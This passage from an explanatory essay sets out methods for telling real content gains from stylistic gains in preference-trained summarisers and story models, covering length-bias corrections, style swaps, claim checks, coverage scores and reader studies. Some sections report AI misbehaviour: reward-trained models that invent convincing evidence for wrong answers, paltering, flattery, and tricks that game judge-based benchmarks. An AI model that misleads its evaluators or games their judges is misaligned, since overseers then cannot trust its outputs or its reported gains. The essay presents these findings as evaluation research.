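The table is consistent with two explanations. The judge may simply like long, formatted answers, in which case 60% is the better estimate of how much the content improved. Or training may have taught the model to add a missing step or a useful example when a prompt called for one, which makes the answer longer and often puts it in a list. In that case, the original 70% is right, and the correction has removed half of a real gain. LMSYS gives the similar example of an explanation of the reasoning, which can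 make an answer both longer and better.

The estimate also depends on the 350 pairs that don't differ in length or formatting. If training had made every answer longer by the same amount, the regression couldn't show how much of the lead came from training and how much from length.

A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the defeats to length. Penalizing large values of φ, the length coefficient, lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

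### Does the judge reward length or information?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, varied length and information separately, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Pasting an answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the result won less than half the time against ordinary answers. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Comprehensive answers won more often than ordinary ones, and brief answers won less often.

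This judge seems to have preferred longer answers mainly because they contained more information, so fully correcting for length would remove some real quality. In Soumik's tests, however, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often preferred padded copies that added no information. An evaluator can run the same two tests on their own judge before deciding how much of a length effect to remove.

### Comparing outputs of equal length

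Matching answers by length avoids the regression's assumption about how preference changes with length. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. They tested Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO training. DPO raised win rates on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca, but by less on AdapAlpaca, so only part of the gain depended on length. Holding length equal had a similar effect in the 2020 summarisation study.

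Comparing outputs of similar length shows which model makes better use of a given amount of space. If a developer gets long references by telling a model to write more, the references may be padded and easy to beat, which would overstate the gain. If the evaluator discards pairs of unequal length, the remaining prompts may be the ones on which training changed least, which would understate it. Discarding can also leave hardly any pairs when the models' lengths differ widely. Ou and colleagues report a 99.2% win rate for SERL's summaries against those of a model trained on ROUGE-L, but SERL's summaries had an average length of 1,190 and the other model's 248.

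Matching is also unstable when groups are small. One simple method averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones, giving both groups equal weight regardless of size. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, the truncation trick raised that score by 40.8 points and the regression-based score by 8.5.

### Rewriting both outputs in a neutral style

A third model can rewrite both models' outputs in the same plain style, and the judge then compares the rewritten versions. If the trained model still wins, its lead comes from something the rewriting kept, such as the facts or the order of the argument. Rewriting also removes features that nobody thought to measure, such as a confident tone.

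The rewriter has to preserve the meaning. For *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), GPT-4.1 reworded both answers in 200 pairs, reusing as few of the original words as possible. The researchers checked 40 of the rewrites and found that 39 kept the meaning. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged nine as changing it. That error rate is low enough for measuring a large gain in chat answers, although this rewriter only had to change the wording, not impose a neutral style.

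A rewriter can also improve one answer more than the other, which is harder to detect. If the untrained model's answer is muddled and the trained model's is clear, a good rewriter will improve the untrained model's answer more. The test will then understate the gain, even if both rewrites keep their original facts.

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) shows how rewriting can change people's verdicts. Its benchmark tests role-play dialogue by pairing human-written lines from novels and scripts with worse lines by models. Readers sometimes chose the model's line, so the team had DeepSeek restyle the human lines to resemble model text. Disagreement with the intended verdict fell from 14.2% to 2.8%. The team concludes that restyling removed a misleading difference in style. But DeepSeek rewrote only the lines that were supposed to win, so it may simply have made them more appealing.

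### Giving the untrained model's output the trained model's style

In a *style swap*, a rewriter edits the untrained model's output to match the trained model's output in length, layout and tone, without adding content. Suppose the trained model wins 70% of comparisons before the swap. If it wins only 52% afterward, style is enough to explain nearly all of its lead. If it still wins 68%, the lead must come mostly from something the rewriter couldn't copy.

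A rewritten output has the rewriter's habits as well as the trained model's style. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. One of its tests measures whether starting with a vowel changes the score a reward model gives a text, using data in which texts that start with a vowel also have more typos. One such text scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6. Comparing these scores would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by two points, but the rewriter had also corrected the typos. *RATE* therefore rewrites the rewrite to start with a vowel again and compares the two rewrites. The second also scored −5.6, so the vowel's estimated effect is zero.

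In a style swap, the evaluator could get much the same protection by passing the trained model's output through the same rewriter, with instructions to keep the output's style. Rewriting is cheap enough for this: in *RATE*, two rounds on 25,000 film reviews cost about $60. The paper's results also suggest that the length bias found in reward models may come mainly from simpler ways of estimating it. This doesn't contradict the findings on padded copies, which used AI judges prompted to compare answers, but it is a reason to test each judge for length bias instead of assuming it.

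No style-swap test seems to exist for a model trained on its own or its peers' judgments. The closest recent design, in *Not X, but When* (2026), targets a single habit, a Mandarin version of the "not X but Y" construction that language models overuse. The researchers wrote one version of each answer with the construction's two halves reordered and another with only the affirmative half. Five reward models and two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared the versions. This edit changes little else in the answer, but the test doesn't cover the model's other habits. Even with such narrow edits, the researchers had to repair 67 of the edited versions.

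### Giving the untrained model the same instructions

The strongest baseline for a model trained to write may be the untrained model with a better prompt. Hu and colleagues wrote a short prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers. With this prompt, GPT-4 had a 70.2% win rate on AlpacaEval against its own answers without it, where 50% would mean no gain. The average across six sets of instructions was 66.5%. GPT-3.5's average rose from 13.9% to 37.4%.

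These gains are as large as many gains from training. For GPT-4 Turbo, the one-line request for as much detail as possible added 14.3 points, nearly as much as SERL's raw gain of 14.8. Length control reduced the prompt's gain to 1.6 points and SERL's to 7.5. The comparison is rough because the models were different, but it suggests that SERL improved its model more than a request for detail would have.

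In the test proposed earlier for SpyRL's stories, both the trained and untrained models should get the civilians' instructions. Otherwise the evaluator may be comparing a model that has a good prompt with one that doesn't. But a tie wouldn't show that either model writes well, because a developer who tries enough prompts can find one that exploits the judge's preferences, just as training does.

### Judges from other families

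A held-out judge helps remove preferences peculiar to the judge that supplied the reward. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order, but the win rates varied. Mistral Large's answers had a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's of 45.5% when Mistral Large judged, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 28.2% when Claude judged. Changing the judge can therefore change the size of a measured gain without changing the ranking, as happened with the three judges used by Motwani and colleagues.

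Agreement between judges is weak evidence if they share a bias. In Soumik's tests, judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all strongly preferred markdown. If a model learned to add headings from a Gemini judge, a Claude judge would probably confirm the gain. GPT-4o would be a better choice because its markdown bias is much smaller, though it is an old model and not a reliable judge of everything else. An evaluator should choose a held-out judge for its measured biases, not only for its maker. SpyRL also had high win rates with a second judge, Gemini, so its gains don't depend on GPT-4o's particular tastes, but they could still come from a bias that both judges share.

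Combining the tests can work better than using either alone. For example, a held-out judge could compare the neutral rewrites, so that a preference for headings shared by both judges wouldn't affect the result. Neither test would catch a false claim that both judges believed. Finding those claims requires fact-checking or human readers.

### What "only style" can mean in fiction

An evaluator can more or less separate a summary's facts from its style, but a story's rhythm, imagery and choice of detail are much of the reason for reading it. If a model rewrites two stories in neutral prose, the judge is left comparing plots. A trained model that had learned to write better sentences would lose its advantage, and the evaluator would wrongly dismiss its improvement as a stylistic trick. Length is also less of a nuisance feature in stories, because a longer scene may have room for a conversation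 that changes how the reader sees a character.

"Only style" has to mean something narrower here, such as a habit that the model applies whether or not the story needs it. *Not X, but When* separates cases where the contrast has a function from cases where it is optional. "It was not grief but relief" can overturn what the reader expected a widow to feel, but if nobody expected grief, the first half is filler. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a regression that counts the construction can't distinguish contrasts that are part of the story's quality from those that are only style.

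Some of a model's habits are visible only across several stories. A reader may enjoy an ending with a striking image, and notice only after twenty stories by the same model that they all end that way. Pairwise tests usually show one story from each model at a time, so a model can have a high win rate even if it repeats itself a lot. An evaluator could let people read several stories by each model before choosing, or count how often the same device appears in answers to unrelated prompts.

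Readers also disagree about which features are faults, as the creative-writing graduates and ordinary readers did when they compared human and AI prose. But an evaluator can still test whether the judge rewards a particular feature. Training had led Meta's story model to write long sentences, but when the researchers got it to write shorter ones, its rubric score didn't change, so the judge apparently hadn't been rewarding the long sentences.

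## What shows that the content itself has improved?

Even a carefully corrected win rate only measures which output a judge prefers. An evaluator can test a summary's content more directly by checking whether its statements are true, how much of the important material it contains, and which questions someone can answer after reading only the summary. Stories have few facts to check, so the evidence has to come from readers and from patterns across many stories.

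### Checking each claim

In a claim check, one language model splits a summary into short statements that make sense by themselves, and another looks for support for each statement in the source. The score is the share of statements that the source supports. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains summarisers with reinforcement learning, uses a small Gemini model to split the summary and replace pronouns with names, and usually GPT-4.1 to check the statements.

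Splitting a summary into separate claims has to preserve the relationships between facts, a rule that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives its annotators. If a summary says that a programme ran over budget because it hired staff too late, both facts could be true even if the late hiring didn't cause the overrun. Some statements can't be checked at all, such as the claim that a company is "very successful". The annotators' guidelines contrast this with the company's revenue for one quarter, which a person can look up.

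Language models seem to split text into claims reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misrepresented its answer, 13 needed more context, and another three claims had been left out.

People asked whether a whole summary is accurate tend to overlook single errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared such verdicts with five AI models' judgments of each sentence. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts were closer to the average of the sentence judgments than to the results of a strict rule that one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Results on the other two were mixed. In summaries that people had labelled faithful, an annotator checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed 61 as errors.

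AI judges also have trouble scoring whole summaries. In *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari et al., 2026), models compressed several documents into 100 words, and an AI judge's score for avoiding invented content fell by about five points out of ten. The researchers attribute the drop to the judge treating omitted details as invented content. A claim check avoids this confusion because it covers only what the summary states.

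The evaluator also has to decide what counts as support for a claim. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026. The human summaries scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, under all four claim-checking methods that used outside sources. On science news, checking against the source document alone reversed the result, because the human writers had added correct background explanations. Checking against the source alone is right if the instructions forbid outside information, but otherwise it penalises useful context.

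### Counting the key facts

A one-sentence summary can get a perfect score on a claim check by stating one true fact. A coverage test therefore starts from the source. Fahimi and colleagues have GPT-4.1 list between 20 and 100 facts from a document, before it sees any summary, and label each as a main point or a supporting detail. Their Fact Preservation Score is

FPS = (main points included / all main points) × (1 − details included / all details)

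A summary with eight of ten main points and two of 20 details scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second factor is the share of details left out, so copying everything reduces the score to zero rather than raising it.

Coverage scores can distinguish models that get similar overall ratings. On three public datasets, an AI judge's average overall scores for five models differed by at most 0.41 points on a ten-point scale. On a set of legal contracts, eight models' scores for avoiding invented content differed by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their FPS ranged from 0.16 to 0.50.

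A wide range of scores doesn't make a metric valid, since random numbers can also vary widely. Fahimi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether readers prefer summaries with a higher FPS. On descriptions of software screenshots, seven of the eight models had a higher FPS than the human writers, who may have had good reasons for including some details. The formula also treats every main point as equally important. FPS is most useful for comparing a model before and after training, on the same list of facts and at similar length.

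### Answering questions from the summary

In a question test, someone answers questions about the source after seeing only the summary. *LongSumEval* (2026) automates this with a language model, which must answer "unanswerable" if the summary doesn't contain the information. It also reverses the test by writing questions about the summary's claims and comparing the answers from the summary with those from the source, which exposes contradictions. *The Summary Loop* used a simpler version as a training reward, with blanked-out keywords instead of questions.

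*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) points out that the method depends on good questions and a good answerer. Questions about trivial details reward the wrong summary. A strong model may also know the answers without reading the summary, so an evaluator should first ask it the questions with no summary and subtract that score from its score with the summary.

When people answer the questions, the test measures how well they understood the text as well as what it contains. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people read summaries of court opinions written either by GPT-4 or by Justia, a legal website. Those who read GPT-4's summaries were more likely to identify the court's decision and rated the summaries as clearer.

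In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people took comprehension tests, scored out of 12, on human-written and AI-written summaries. Everyone read the human-written summaries first, so practice could have helped them with the AI-written ones, although a check for learning within the first set found no significant effect. Having half the readers start with the AI-written summaries would have balanced out any practice effect.

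### Equal preference, unequal content

Suppose two models each summarise a report on a water programme in eight statements. The report has ten main points and 20 supporting details, and the evaluator writes one question about each main point. These invented results show how a preference test can miss a large difference:

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who prefer it | 50% | 50% |
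| Statements the report supports | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Main points included | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Details included | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Fact Preservation Score | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Questions answered correctly | 7 | 4 |
| Questions answered wrongly | 0 | 1 |

B might have won half the votes because its prose was smoother. But one of its unsupported statements is that costs fell when they rose, which makes its answer wrong. A 50% win rate would hide a real gain if B came from the untrained model and A from the trained one, and serious damage if the order were reversed.

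Even these tests treat every reader alike, though a doctor and a researcher may need different facts from the same paper. For *Information Satisfaction* (2026), Cachola, Kriz and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, including nurses, researchers and students, and had them ask questions from their own work. Each volunteer compared pairs of summaries in a small knockout tournament and could reject both. Neither traditional scores nor AI judges agreed well with the volunteers' choices.

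### Blind ratings by experts and ordinary readers

Rating several qualities separately can show where one text is better than another. Liu and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, without knowing who wrote it. The human summaries scored higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human writers on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Overall, the crowd workers ranked the human summary above each model's 66% to 90% of the time. A gain in informativeness is better evidence of improved content than a gain in coherence alone.

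As in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the choice of readers can reverse the result for fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and three commercial models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The readers were 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. They made 10,920 blind comparisons between human and AI passages. For writing quality, the published odds ratios translate into these win rates for the AI passages:

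| How the AI produced the passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the trained writers' greater sensitivity to signs of AI writing. They chose a prompted passage less often the higher it scored on an AI-text detector, while general readers were much less affected. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. The trained writers had probably read enough fiction to recognise stock phrases that seemed fresh to others. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs the detector relied on, and the trained writers' preference then reversed.

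The trained writers' judgments aren't necessarily more correct than other readers'. They share an education that values particular kinds of prose, and imitating a prize-winning author suits their taste. A model for general readers needs to please those readers, but if only they prefer a new model to the old one, the developer should check whether it relies on devices that become tiresome with repetition.

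### How many readers are enough?

The number of readers depends on the size of the gain and on how far their verdicts are independent. The table gives the number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate, at the usual 5% significance level:

| True win rate | Judgments |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 50 |

The 38 judgments behind Meta's RL-XAR couldn't have distinguished a 55% win rate from chance.

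Judgments from the same reader aren't fully independent, because one person may consistently like longer sentences. Nor are several judgments of the same pair. An approximate correction is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of judgments, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ten people make 20 judgments each and their own verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 judgments are worth only 69 independent ones. Spread over 50 people making four each, they are worth 154. Recruiting more readers therefore helps more than giving the same few people more work.

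The two groups are also likely to differ in how much their members agree with each other. For the quality of prompted passages, Cohen's kappa was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers. After fine-tuning, it was 0.67 and 0.12. The general readers had a small but clear average preference for the prompted AI passages, so their low kappa doesn't mean they chose at random. A sample of several hundred people with different tastes can give a good estimate of the average preference even if any two of them often disagree.

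If kappa is treated as the correlation between readers' judgments of the same pair, 600 judgments from three readers on each of 200 pairs of stories are equivalent to about 330 independent judgments at a kappa of 0.41, and about 520 at a kappa of 0.08. Adding new pairs therefore improves an expert study more than adding readers to existing pairs. Low agreement may even be correct for summaries that answer a reader's own question, because Cachola and colleagues argue that readers with different backgrounds should disagree about the same summary.

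### Measuring slop and repetition

Besides hiding repetition across texts, a blind comparison gives no reason for the verdict. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, looked for reasons by asking 19 people, including writers, journalists, linguists and philosophers, what makes a text slop. The answers produced seven faults:

- low information density
- irrelevance
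- factual errors
- bias
- repetitive or formulaic structure
- incoherence
- an unsuitable tone, including wordiness and unnatural language

Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to questions. They hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.11. But in the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with another's. Texts with more marked passages were also more likely to be labelled slop, with a correlation of 0.63. Counting marked faults is therefore a better measure than asking for a single verdict. Irrelevance, low density and tone were among the strongest signs of slop in news, while factual and structural faults were among the strongest in short answers.

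AI judges did poorly at identifying slop. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled 3% to 8% of texts as slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and their agreement with the editors was close to zero. When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it marked at least one fault in 80% of the news articles, and the editors did so in 82%. GPT-5's precision of 81% and recall of 83% are about what random marking at the same rate would produce, so they are weak evidence for the team's conclusion that it broadly agreed with the editors about which articles contain faults. Newer models may do better, but a developer should test that against human markings before using one to count slop.

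Programs can count repetition without judging quality. The *type-token ratio* is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, so a moving-average version calculates it over windows of equal length. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries had a more varied vocabulary than the models' summaries by both measures on all five datasets. Models from different companies also wrote in similar styles.

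Word counts don't detect grammatical patterns that repeat with different words. For example, "A quiet room, a broken clock, a folded letter" uses the same grammatical sequence three times. A program can find these *syntactic templates* by replacing each word with its part of speech and counting the sequences that recur. To measure variety between samples, the evaluator can count the sequences shared by several answers to one prompt, and then those shared by answers to unrelated prompts. The second count is more revealing because answers to the same prompt, such as stories about a lighthouse, can share words simply because they share a topic.

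For plots, a person can label each story's central conflict and ending, then calculate the chance that two randomly chosen stories have the same label. Suppose an untrained model uses five kinds of ending equally often, so the chance of a match is 5 × 0.2², or 20%. If the trained model ends 70% of its stories with a reconciliation and 10% in each of three other ways, the chance rises to 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%, which means its endings are less varied. More variety isn't always better, because a model can achieve it by adding irrelevant events.

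### When approval rises without substance

Human readers can catch faults that AI judges miss, but training can also produce answers that fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on preference rewards and asked people to check the models' answers. The 35 evaluators who checked answers to questions about long passages had three minutes per answer and access to the passage. The ten students who checked programs had ten minutes and could run tests.

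After training, people accepted the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the question-answering task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. In question answering, people used the full three minutes for both the original and trained models, so they didn't try less hard.

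A later review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. The code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to roughly a tenth of that, and in about 87% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but had no way to check it.

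The reviewers reran one of the three experiments with a newer model, full passages and other fixes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the incomplete passages, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, arguing that human evaluators lack time to check everything.

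The review didn't repeat the human tests, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. But the experiment is no longer good evidence about normal preference training. It is better evidence of what happens when neither the writer nor the judge has the information needed to be right. An evaluator who asks people to compare summaries without showing them the source also leaves the judges without that information.

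Other evidence doesn't depend on that experiment. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. It also cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Approval can still accompany real improvement, as it did for the court summaries, so an evaluator needs to measure both.

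### A test plan for a claimed gain

Suppose a developer reports that a trained model wins 70% of comparisons with its starting model. An evaluator could test the claim in this order, with the cheapest steps first:

1. **Test the measures.** Take some good outputs and add padding, add off-topic sentences, delete a main point or insert a false one. A useful measure of content should ignore the padding and respond to the other changes. Most of the AI judges' scores in *Information Satisfaction* changed steadily when another model lengthened or shortened a summary without changing its content.
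2. **Repeat the comparison fairly.** Use new prompts, give both models the same detailed instructions, and have a held-out judge see each pair in both orders. Include several training runs if possible. If the lead disappears, better instructions can replace the training, whatever kind of gain it produced.
3. **Remove differences in style.** Compare outputs of equal length, then do a style swap. For stories, limit the swap to habits that serve no purpose in the story.
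4. **Measure the content of summaries.** Check each claim, count the main points and ask questions that someone must answer from the summary alone.
5. **Recruit blind readers.** Give them the source and enough time to use it. For stories, recruit trained writers and ordinary readers separately and ask about particular qualities as well as overall preference.
6. **Read many outputs together.** Count repeated phrases, grammatical patterns and plots, and have people mark the faults of slop.

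Steps 3 to 6 should produce different patterns depending on what the model has learned:

| Test | Mainly substance | Mainly style | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length and style swap | The lead remains | The lead nearly disappears | The lead shrinks |
| Claims, main points and answers | Some improve and none get worse | No improvement | Small or uneven improvement |
| Readers of stories | Both groups prefer the trained model, including for plot and character | Only one group does, or the gain is mostly in fluency | Both do, by very different margins |
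| Many outputs together | No more repetition than before | The same devices recur | Some new habits appear |

A trained summariser's win rate might fall from 70% to 58% after a style swap, which would mean that most of its lead came from style. Its content would still have improved if its summaries included an average of 5.8 of ten main points, up from 5.0 before training, with no change in length or in the share of supported claims. But if that share had fallen from 95% to 85%, many readers would be worse off with the trained model, even if they still preferred its summaries.
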